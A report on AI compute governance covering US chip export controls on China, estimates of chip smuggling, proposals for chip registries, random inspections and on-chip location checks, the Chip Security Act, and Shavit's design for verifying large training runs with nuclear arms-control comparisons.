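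The revision also extended the chip controls to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States would approve most sales there, except to buyers whose headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could therefore no longer take delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

### Did policy research produce the controls?

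The controls broadly resembled what CSET had been recommending since 2020, and several people had moved from CSET into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held a senior technology post in the White House from early 2021 to mid-2022. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's recommendations on equipment, joined the staff of the National Security Council. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, was the Council's senior director for technology. He discussed technology competition with China at a public Brookings Institution event, *Global China* (2022), a week before the rule came out.

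This shows that people who knew CSET's work well were in a position to use it, but not how much of the rule came from them. Comparing the rule with CSET's earlier recommendations helps answer that question.

BIS and Khan were fairly close on equipment. BIS set its threshold for processors at 16 or 14 nanometres, within the range of 28 to 5 that Khan had considered. But Khan had given lithography priority, and the machines BIS newly listed were all deposition equipment. The Netherlands and Japan announced limits on advanced lithography machines in 2023.

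The rule's chip controls went against Khan's advice to let civilian exports continue. BIS presumed denial of export licenses for every buyer in China. Its argument about military-civil fusion explains this decision, since an exporter cannot apply Khan's distinction if nobody can tell a civilian customer from a military one.

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) had given the broader reasoning three weeks before the rule. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He was encouraged by the controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia that year, which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Sullivan did not credit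 any research body with the change. CSET was not the only group that had advised tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Sullivan's hosts, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had grown out of a national commission on AI that had also pressed for them.

The government had also been restricting technology exports to Chinese organisations for years. In 2015, four years before CSET existed, BIS restricted exports to the National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres because it believed their machines supported nuclear weapons work. It extended the restrictions to more Chinese supercomputer organisations in 2019 and 2021. In 2019 the Trump administration barred American companies from supplying the telecoms company Huawei without a licence, and in 2020 it used a foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad with American tools. BIS revised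 that rule in 2022 to cover the 28 organisations.

The evidence that CSET had some influence is reasonably good for the equipment controls, where its recommendations were detailed and their author was in government. It is weak for the chip test, which departs from CSET's proposal. Showing that research produced the controls would require drafting papers or testimony from the officials involved, and an explanation of why a government that had already imposed export controls on Huawei would have stopped there without the research. CSET more likely helped officials see where the supply chain was vulnerable than persuaded them to act. Nothing in the rule or in Sullivan's speech suggests that GovAI's AI safety arguments played any part.

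### What the rule changed for researchers

After October 2022, advocates of compute governance, which had been mostly a proposal, could point to a government that had written limits on AI chips into law and persuaded other countries to follow. "Compute governance is happening," Heim told Wiblin and Harris. He had once worried that it was happening without much knowledge, but officials were now consulting people who understood the hardware. He also said that he had no background on China and had been drawn into the subject because the rule was about chips.

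The A800 gave researchers a specific problem to work on. Heim was concerned about large clusters, but an export rule has to describe a single chip, and anyone can connect single chips. He already wanted the cap on linked chips that he and his co-authors would propose in 2024. Without that cap, regulators had to use proxies such as link speed, which manufacturers could design around.

Heim called enforcement "another big question", because nobody tracked AI chips after they left the seller. The rule governed the movement of hardware, so a Chinese company might still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Export rules also gave regulators no way to see what a legally sold chip was being used to compute. Much of the research in 2023 was about these gaps.

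Heim also thought export controls could serve safety if the United States and its allies supplied chips only to countries that agreed to rules on responsible use, which would keep developers from moving abroad to escape those rules. This would require a different policy from the one BIS had adopted, because access to chips would depend on how a buyer behaved rather than on whether it was in China. The offer would work only if the countries receiving it believed that good behaviour could get them the chips.

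The connection with China probably both helped and hurt compute governance. Heim said that when he raised compute with people, they often replied that it was already happening, "but it's happening to China". This made compute look like a practical policy tool but also like a weapon, and he said he would rather have had a treaty. Safety came up only once in the public comments that BIS summarised in 2023. One person wrote that AI and supercomputers needed monitoring because they might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world at large, and BIS replied only that it agreed.

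### Contemporary doubts

American companies were worried about losing revenue. Commenters told BIS that sales in China funded research in the United States, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American companies. BIS replied that it valued trade with China and had kept the controls focused, but that it had to protect national security despite these concerns. It also cited the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided more than $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry.

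The fear proved exaggerated for Nvidia, at least in the short run, because demand elsewhere was so strong that its revenue more than doubled in each of the two fiscal years after the rule. Makers of chipmaking equipment had no comparable boom in demand, and CSIS expected the loss of Chinese sales to reduce their research budgets.

Some people doubted that the controls would affect China's military at all, since most weapons use old chips. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons might not need the best chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. Heim similarly said that the chip inside a missile is closer to the one in a washing machine, while the calculations for the missile's trajectory may run on a supercomputer. This is a better argument for controls on large computers than for a ban on sales to every Chinese company.

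The most serious objection was that the controls would push China to build its own industry. Anderljung had warned in 2021 that overusing the bottleneck would have this effect, and after the rule came out a commenter told BIS that Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials had already received "a significant boost". BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill the gaps, but said it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip of 2023. Burn Lin, a former vice-president of TSMC, said SMIC should be able to reach 5 nanometres on the same machines, though CSIS noted that its costs might be higher and more of its chips might be defective.

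The claim that the controls made China try harder is plausible but difficult to measure, because China had set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and Chinese companies had already learned from the treatment of Huawei not to rely on American suppliers. The Huawei chip is weaker evidence than it first appears for the separate claim that China would succeed, because SMIC made it on foreign equipment, including ASML's immersion machines. The chip suggests that the equipment controls had come too late or left too much out. Heim was more confident about the equipment controls than about the chip controls, which he called "more debatable". If he was right, the chip controls had the less certain benefit even though they carried the larger political risk, since cutting off chips gives Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy Chinese ones.

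The remaining doubt was whether allies would match the controls. Khan had written that broad controls by the United States alone would fail, but BIS acted before negotiating with allies. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment. Chinese chipmakers stocked up anyway, buying from Dutch and Japanese suppliers while those countries prepared their own rules. The allied rules were also narrower. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. CSIS called the overall response "piecemeal". Heim noted, however, that ASML's machines contain American lasers and software, so Washington could put pressure on the Dutch. CSIS considered it only "a hypothesis" that the United States and its allies could slow China significantly.

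Buyers could also evade the rule by smuggling chips, and estimates of how many they obtained this way became the main argument for tracking chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration kept tightening the controls until its last days. In January 2025 it issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, with larger allowances for companies and countries that accepted certain conditions. The rule resembled Heim's idea of chips in return for good conduct, although most of the conditions concerned security and preventing the diversion of chips to China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

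The Trump administration's policy on China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia warned investors that unsold stock and cancelled commitments could cost it $5.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that selling such chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Khan and Flynn had also wanted this dependence, but as a means of refusing chips to some users. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which suggests that by then it cared more about independence than about access to a second-rate chip.

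In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the 2022 limit.

BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high to qualify. Exporters must show that the sales will not cause a shortage in the United States, and an independent laboratory there must test the chips. China may receive no more than half the quantity of a product that American customers buy.

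## Tracking chips after sale: the registry and inspection proposals of 2023

In the IAPS report *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) wrote that BIS was enforcing the October 2022 rule without knowing where exported AI chips were or who was supposed to own them. They recommended a chip registry, an official record of who owns each chip and where it should be. Three weeks later, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Erich Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist. It added a plan for random inspections and calculated how many inspections BIS would need.

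BIS usually checked on buyers by visiting them. In 2021 it made about 1,000 checks in 49 countries, covering all kinds of controlled goods. It had nine export control officers abroad, one of whom was responsible for six countries, and its 2023 budget was $191 million. An officer visiting a data centre could count the chips but had no record to compare the count with.

Both papers aimed to limit chip smuggling rather than eliminate it. Grunewald and Aird worried about a flow of more than 25,000 of the latest chips a year, which they thought would sustain at least one leading Chinese AI lab. OpenAI reportedly used roughly 25,000 chips to train GPT-4. CNAS hoped to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but designed its inspections to detect 10,000 missing ones. That threshold makes random sampling practical, because inspectors can detect thousands of missing chips without checking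 most of the rest.

### How the scheme would work

BIS would first require anyone who exported a high-performance AI chip, or passed it on abroad, to report its model and serial number, the end user and the building it was going to. BIS had required similar reports for powerful computers in the 1990s. Its staff would keep the entries in a database, or even a spreadsheet. Owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Grunewald and Aird thought that large vendors already held most of this information in their sales software, and that compliance would take each exporter about one full-time employee.

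A registry would help BIS even without dedicated inspections, because officers on ordinary visits would know which serial numbers to look for. But exporters and resellers might omit sales or enter false details, and Grunewald and Aird conceded that these sellers would have little reason to be accurate if nobody checked.

Under the CNAS plan, BIS would pick serial numbers at random every two weeks and notify the chips' owners. In the cheapest version, each owner would have a short time to mail the chip to one of about 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would match the chip to its registry entry, look for tampering, check where the parcel came from and return the chip within a day or two. If an owner could not produce a chip, BIS could open an investigation, visit the owner's premises, or issue a temporary order barring the owner from buying more.

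Data-centre operators would not welcome removing working chips for inspection. CNAS replied that they already remove chips that fail. It estimated that about 5 per cent of these chips fail each year, so an operator with 2,000 chips replaces around 100 a year, and inspections would add one more removal. The 5 per cent is a rough extrapolation from an older chip in a single supercomputer. On Nvidia's own reliability figures, the operator would replace only about 13 a year, which is still far more than the one removed for inspection.

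### The number of inspections

Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them are missing. A chip drawn at random is in its proper place with probability 1 − N/S. If BIS draws n chips, and n is small compared with S, the probability that all of them are in place is about (1 − N/S)^n. To have a probability p of finding at least one missing chip, BIS needs

1 − (1 − N/S)^n = p.

Moving the terms around and taking logarithms gives the formula in the CNAS paper:

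n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million. If 10,000 of these, or 1%, were missing, inspectors would need to check about 229 chips chosen at random to have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was missing (ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229). Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year.

If the same 10,000 chips went missing from a stock of 10 million, the missing share would be a tenth as large, so BIS would need about 2,300 inspections in each round. CNAS summarises both cases as inspecting one chip in every 2,000 each year. The scheme is much less likely to detect smaller losses. If 1,000 chips were missing from a million, 229 inspections would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding one of them.

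CNAS describes the result as 90 per cent confidence that large-scale smuggling has not happened, which slightly overstates it. The formula gives a 90 per cent chance of an alarm if 10,000 chips are missing. After a round with no alarm, BIS's estimate of the chance of smuggling should also depend on its estimate beforehand. If BIS had thought it equally likely that 10,000 chips were missing or that none were, it should now put the chance of smuggling at 9 per cent. If it had been 90 per cent sure of smuggling, it should still put the chance at 47 per cent.

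The calculation also assumes that the inspected chips are a fair sample of all exported chips. This assumption fails if smuggled chips are missing from the registry, because BIS can never select them for inspection. Grunewald and Aird noted that a registry of exports would omit chips sold inside the United States, and they were unsure whether BIS had the authority to require reports of domestic sales. CNAS suggested inspecting trusted companies less often and perhaps exempting small purchases. This would save effort, but inspections that found no problems would then be weak evidence that the trusted companies had complied.

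Inspectors must also recognise when a chip in their sample is missing. If half of the missing chips could pass inspection, for example with forged serial numbers, BIS would need 459 inspections per round instead of 229. The short notice matters because an owner with enough time might be able to get a missing chip back before the inspection.

CNAS estimated that the full scheme would cost $10–12 million a year, or about 5 per cent of BIS's budget. Most of this would pay for staff. Three people at headquarters and one in each of 30 offices, at $300,000 each including overheads, would cost $9.9 million. Replacement chips to lend to owners would cost $800,000 a year and inspection equipment $120,000. Each inspection would add about $200, so increasing inspections from 500 to 5,000 a year would raise the total from $10.9 million to $11.8 million. A pilot using BIS's existing inspectors might cost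 less than $1 million.

Cloud companies might object to a central record of their hardware. Grunewald and Aird answered that businesses, not individuals, own almost all of these chips, and that the US government already tracks some devices containing radioactive material. Their answer is persuasive for a list of serial numbers and addresses, which doesn't show what the chips are computing.

### Forecasts and later estimates

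There was little chip smuggling in October 2023. Grunewald and Aird guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China illegally that year, with a 95 per cent interval from 25 to 5,000. Their central estimate for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 25,000, assuming that people linked to the Chinese state organised smuggling on a large scale and the United States took no new measures against it. CNAS expected thousands to tens of thousands a year under similar conditions, and some of its simulations reached hundreds of thousands.

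Later estimates are far higher.

| Estimate | Period covered | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | 25–5,000 (95%) |
| Grunewald and Aird, 2023, if organised | 2025 | 5,500 chips | 150–200,000 (95%) |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 (90%) |
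| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000–751,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million (90%) |

The estimate for 2024 comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which collected reports from six news outlets and used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from the known cases. The paper also found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

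Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. The first model covered chips leaving lawful sales channels. Epoch added up the publicly alleged cases, discounted them because some allegations may be false, and scaled the result up to include undiscovered cases. The second covered chips on sale in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each handled, then adjusted for buyers who did not use sellers. It ran both models many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and a weighted average of the two models gave the combined figure of 660,000. Epoch puts this at roughly a third of China's total AI compute.

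The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range starts at 10 per cent and ends at 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

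Epoch's interval may also be too narrow. Epoch acknowledges that averaging the two models shrinks the spread, and the lower end of the combined range is higher than that of either model alone. Both models rely partly on the same press reports, so their errors may not cancel out. Epoch also based its model of the market in China on the CNAS estimate, so its agreement with CNAS is not independent confirmation. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but a total on the order of 100,000 a year or more seems likely.

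On these figures, the central 2023 forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 50. Policy changes explain part of the error. Grunewald and Aird thought there would be almost no smuggling if Chinese companies could buy enough A800s and H800s legally, but BIS restricted both chips later the same month and also restricted the H20 for part of 2025. A stronger motive to smuggle cannot explain the whole gap, because Grunewald and Aird had already assumed that somebody would organise large-scale smuggling. They also adjusted their overall figure for a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks from a distance, and in hindsight this adjustment was probably in the wrong direction. They were right that smuggling would grow and that BIS should act before it did.

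The higher estimates strengthen the case for inspections. If 140,000 chips were missing from a registered stock of 10 million, 164 random inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. In a stock of 1 million, 16 inspections would be enough. A modest pilot could have detected the smuggling in 2024, provided that the smuggled chips were in the registry, but BIS had no such programme. In June 2025 CNAS was still recommending that BIS require notice of exports and changes of ownership, which would have created much the same record. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

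### Location checks and licences on the chip

A registry depends on people to report and inspect. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed having the chips themselves do some of this work. The report noted that related features were already common. For instance, iPhones block unauthorised programs, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

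A chip's location is one of the simpler things to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored on it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem further away than it is. The owner can therefore prove that a chip is in an approved region without revealing what it is computing. In 2025 CNAS recommended that BIS make such proofs a condition of importing controlled chips.

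*Secure, Governable Chips* goes beyond location tracking and proposes a security module that would block chips with unapproved or outdated software and, where the rules required it, enforce the renewable operating licences mentioned earlier. The module could also support reports about training runs. The paper estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make this secure enough.

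Chips are hard to secure against their owners, who have physical access to them. Companies generally design commercial security features to keep out remote intruders, but a smuggler, perhaps with a government's help, could take a chip apart in a laboratory. If the smuggler extracted its secret key, another device could impersonate the chip from an approved location. Aarne and his co-authors suggested first making chips "tamper-evident", so that interference leaves permanent marks, and later developing chips that resist it. Someone would have to look at the chips to find those marks, so the plan still needed ownership records and, in some settings, inspections. More than a year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem, along with protecting the owner's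 data.

Buyers also have to trust the chip. CNAS argued that its mechanisms needed no secret monitoring or "back doors" (hidden ways in). This is a fair defence of a location check, in which the owner proves only where the chip is, but a weaker defence of operating licences, which exist to let a manufacturer or regulator stop a chip against its owner's wishes. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quoted Fist suggesting that chips might allow a model's release only after it had passed a safety test. A foreign customer could reasonably worry that a feature sold as an anti-smuggling measure would later be used for other purposes.

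Nvidia objected publicly in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Reber's argument is strong against a remote off-switch but much weaker against a check that only establishes where a chip is.

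### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted to unauthorized places. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chipmakers would also have to share credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

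That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which is not supported by any written record and which Nvidia did not confirm. Industry executives told the Hindustan Times that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups said it would shift business to Chinese competitors. This may be true of some buyers, though customers who want the fastest chips have few alternatives.

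Nvidia has since weakened the technical objection. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track its processors' location for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Such software can help with cooperative customers, but the announcement does not show that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

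The bill's prospects improved when senators put it, with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, into their version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported the Chinese government's objection to the move. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Unnamed people told Eastland that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the negotiators needed agreed to include the measures in the final bill. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published nor passed the final text, so the Act was not yet law.

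The US Senate has passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information brings in, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. CNAS had recommended such rewards in 2025.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so the Act would not necessarily put a location check on every chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that periodic audits need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the sampling formula, which works only if owners cannot predict which chips BIS will ask to see. The Commerce Department could still require random selection and short notice when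 it writes the rules.

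## Verifying training runs: Shavit's monitoring design of March 2023

An inspector who finds a chip at its registered address still does not know what it has computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023), Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard University, proposed a way to find out. (Chinchilla was a language model DeepMind had trained the year before.) His design would let a government check whether anyone had broken an agreed rule on training large models, without seeing the developer's data or model.

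In Shavit's design, a Prover trains models and wants to show a Verifier, either a national regulator or an international body, that it has kept the rules. The Prover may be a company or a state with skilled hackers, and Shavit assumes that it will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. A Prover that refuses inspection reveals that it is not complying, as a company does when it turns away its auditors. The design therefore cannot stop a state that is willing to break an agreement openly.

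Shavit wanted a more selective tool than export controls, such as the US rule of October 2022, which block harmless training along with dangerous training. If the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for the restricted chips, and could check that Chinese companies kept to them, the United States might be able to lift some of its restrictions.

The design could support several kinds of rule, because the Verifier would learn, or could test, these things about a run:

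- the total compute;
- the training data, for instance whether it included code for breaking into computers;
- the training method, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward;
- the finished model's scores on agreed tests of ability.

A rule could combine criteria, for example by forbidding developers to train a model beyond a certain score if they had used a lot of reinforcement learning on code. Governments could require developers to report such runs, get approval first, or add safety measures to the finished model. Shavit left the choice of thresholds to later work.

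### Snapshots, transcripts and a directory

The first layer of the design is on the chip. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds some of the weights and updates them after every step. Shavit proposed that the chip's firmware, the basic software that operates it, should interrupt training at random moments, copy those weights to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of characters that identifies a file. Anyone with the original file can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backwards from it to the file or find a different file that matches. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts.

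Snapshots must come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load other weights just before each one. They should also be rare, because chips in a cluster wait for one another and pausing one may pause the rest. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

A hash does not show whether a training run broke a rule, so the second layer requires the Prover to document the run that produced it. During training the Prover saves a "training transcript" containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the Prover must produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. An unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same weights, because there are millions or billions of them.

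The Verifier then has to check that the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues had developed a method that takes less, called proof of learning, for developers who wanted to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The Verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one. If a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and the Verifier repeats ten, the check takes 1 per cent of the compute used in the original run.

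Short segments also reduce the effect of noise. Small variations in the hardware cause two repetitions of the same training to diverge. The difference can become large over a whole run, but over a short segment it stays small enough for the Verifier to set a tight limit on it.

The Prover will not want to hand over its data and weights for verification. Shavit therefore proposed that both sides agree on a neutral cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The Prover gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. It later loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments of training and reports a pass or a fail. The same cluster can test whether the run complied with the rules, for example by measuring the final model's scores.

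The third layer is a directory of who owns each AI chip. Without it, a Prover could train on chips that the Verifier didn't know about. The directory resembles the registries proposed later that year, except that Shavit wanted an international group of governments to start it at the factory. He counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Monitors would count the chips produced there, and each company that handled them would be responsible for any that went missing in its possession.

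### How many chips to inspect

Shavit added physical inspections because owners can tamper with their chips, which makes the chips' own reports unreliable. Inspectors would either visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering. A single chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

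His formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
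| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The run in the example needs H/a, or about 114,600 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, the Prover must use about 3,820 chips, which is 3.82 per cent of its stock. The chance that a given chip used in the run has logged at least one snapshot in that time is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. A randomly chosen chip from the stock therefore has a 3.63 per cent chance of carrying evidence. The remaining calculation is the same as for finding missing chips, and ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0363) gives about 62 inspections a month, or about 760 a year. Shavit's table gives 771. The small difference probably comes from the common approximation of ln(1 − x) as −x.

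The factor Tm/T is there because a run that lasts several monitoring periods goes through several rounds of inspection. A Prover who used fewer chips for longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, according to Shavit, and one who spread the work over more chips would increase that chance.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
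|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 121 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,820 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to detect because they use many chips, but finding a run as small as GPT-3's among 10 million chips would take millions of inspections a year, which no agency could manage.

A snapshot from the first H operations of a run doesn't prove that the run was large, since the Prover might have stopped there. The formula's 90 per cent figure therefore applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. To catch runs of H operations, a Verifier has to halve H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

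Several Provers might also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, and a state could order its companies to do so. The Verifier would then have to treat all the chips in the world as one stock. Shavit estimated what this would take with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Because the run would need fewer of these faster chips, the number of inspections triples to about 232,000 a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

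The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity and falls in proportion to the minimum size of training run that governments want to catch, so the scheme may not stay as affordable as the comparison suggests. If capacity grew tenfold and that threshold stayed the same, the agency would need more than 2,000 inspectors. It would stay small only if governments kept raising the threshold, and so stopped looking for runs they had once considered dangerous.

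### What the design left unsolved

Shavit wanted to break a large problem into narrower technical ones, several of which were hard. He did not claim to have a deployable system.

The most important part of the design was the transcript check. Other researchers had already fooled the original version of proof of learning, so Shavit needed something stronger, which he called "proof of training transcript". Proof of learning guards against an outsider who has copied a finished model, but here the forger is the developer, who knows the true history of the run and might spend more than the run cost to hide it. Under Shavit's definition, a genuine transcript should nearly always pass, the Verifier should need at most J units of time to check it, and a forger should need at least F units to produce a false transcript that passes. He had no method that provably met this definition with a low J and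 a high F.

To make forgery harder, Shavit suggested requiring the Prover to start each run from random weights generated by an agreed procedure, so that it could not present one long run as several short ones. The Prover could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training, when it could not yet know which weights the chips would record. Committing to data in advance works badly for reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions produce much of the data. This gap matters more now because developers rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, which might deter a cautious cheat but would not amount to a proof.

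Another problem was that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might not be able to upgrade or even find these chips. Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips replaced them. Smuggling makes this less reassuring, because the run in the example needs fewer than 4,000 H100s, about 3 per cent of the number of chips that CNAS thinks smugglers took to China in 2024.

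The firmware also had no reliable way to recognise AI training. Scientists use the same chips for other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and the chips' owners could reasonably object to having this work logged. Shavit thought that until somebody found a way to tell the difference, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that the Prover allowed the Verifier to monitor. This is a large concession, because if a Prover with 100,000 chips could keep 5 per cent of them out of the system, it could complete the example run on those 5,000 alone.

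Shavit's design did not cover small training runs, further training of existing models (which takes little compute), or models whose weights someone had already copied. Monitoring these would mean policing personal computers, which Shavit considered unacceptable.

### The nuclear comparison

Shavit compared his problem with the one governments faced over uranium, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Mauricio Baker of Stanford University examined the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He reviewed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the US-Soviet (later US-Russian) arms-limitation treaties, and the bans on nuclear tests, and asked whether states had already accepted anything as difficult as inspecting AI chips.

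The methods were often simple. States that had promised not to build nuclear weapons declared how much nuclear material they had and where it was. IAEA inspectors then counted, weighed and sampled it, and used seals and cameras to monitor material in storage. American and Soviet inspectors measured each other's missiles, sometimes with tape measures. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their details.

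According to Baker, the strongest verification system for each type of treaty has had no known major failures, but weaker predecessors have. Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons in secret facilities while under this system. Iraq came close to building a bomb, and the IAEA did not learn of the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, although part of it was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Many states then accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. Baker calls the Protocol "nearly untested" against secret facilities, because no state is known to have tried to build one under it.

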